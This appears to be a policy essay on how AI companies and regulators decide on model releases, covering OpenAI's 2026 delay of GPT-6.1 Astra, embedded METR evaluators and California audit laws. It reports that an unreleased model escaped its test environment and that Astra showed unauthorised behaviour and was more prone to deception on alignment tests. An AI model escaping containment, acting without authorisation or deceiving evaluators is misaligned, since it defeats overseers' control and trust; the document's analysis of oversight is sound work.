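OpenAI has held back its work more than once in 2026 because of safety concerns. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also mentions "preliminary evidence" that another model, Astra, "may meet" the company's threshold for critical hacking ability. OpenAI therefore slowed down without knowing that Astra had crossed the threshold, or even saying that it probably had.

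On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It was more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI would not release the model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reports that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

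OpenAI didn't need an estimate of extinction risk to decide to hold back Astra 6.1. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the model had scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models. OpenAI could know this by comparing test results. It also needed a judgement about harm to justify holding the model back, but perhaps a fairly weak one. Suppose the company would lose 1 unit by waiting for the next version and 50 units if there were a serious incident, which could happen only if it released this version. It should then wait if the probability of an incident was above 2 percent.

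If OpenAI had set its bar in advance, its staff needed to know only that the model had failed to meet it. They would have judged the probability earlier, when they chose the bar. A fixed bar makes it harder for a company to justify a bad release to itself. But a badly chosen bar will produce bad decisions however carefully people apply it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI chose its bar well. Jackson thinks OpenAI was probably right to shelve the model but argues that a private company shouldn't make that decision.

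### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Placing outside evaluators inside the companies could reduce this dependence on them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators place in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

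Embedded evaluators can learn things that tests of a finished model can't reveal, such as how often agents break rules during ordinary work, how quickly staff notice, and whether a fix lasts. This would help them know whether, say, a safeguard catches at least 90 percent of unauthorised actions. Such facts bear on both the risk and how well a policy would work. For example, if evaluators found that safeguards improved a great deal during a short delay, officials would have a much better estimate of the delay's effect, r.

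An official gains this knowledge only if she can trust the evaluators enough and they are allowed to share it with her. A redaction could remove the detail she needed to decide. Evaluators who depend on a company for access also have some reason to avoid offending it, even when it can't veto their reports. Casper and colleagues propose that governments require independent assessments, which would reduce this problem because a company could no longer end the arrangement when it disliked the findings.

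California doesn't yet require such assessments. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that SB 813 creates a voluntary system of government-approved auditors and that AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register from 2029, but neither law requires developers to undergo an audit. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory verification and embedded auditors by 16 November. The recommendations were not yet public when Moses wrote on the day of the deadline.

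An official deciding whether to allow a model's release next month needs to know about that model, and an evaluator who has watched its developers train and test it may be able to tell her. Better access of this kind won't give anyone a reliable probability of extinction by 2100.
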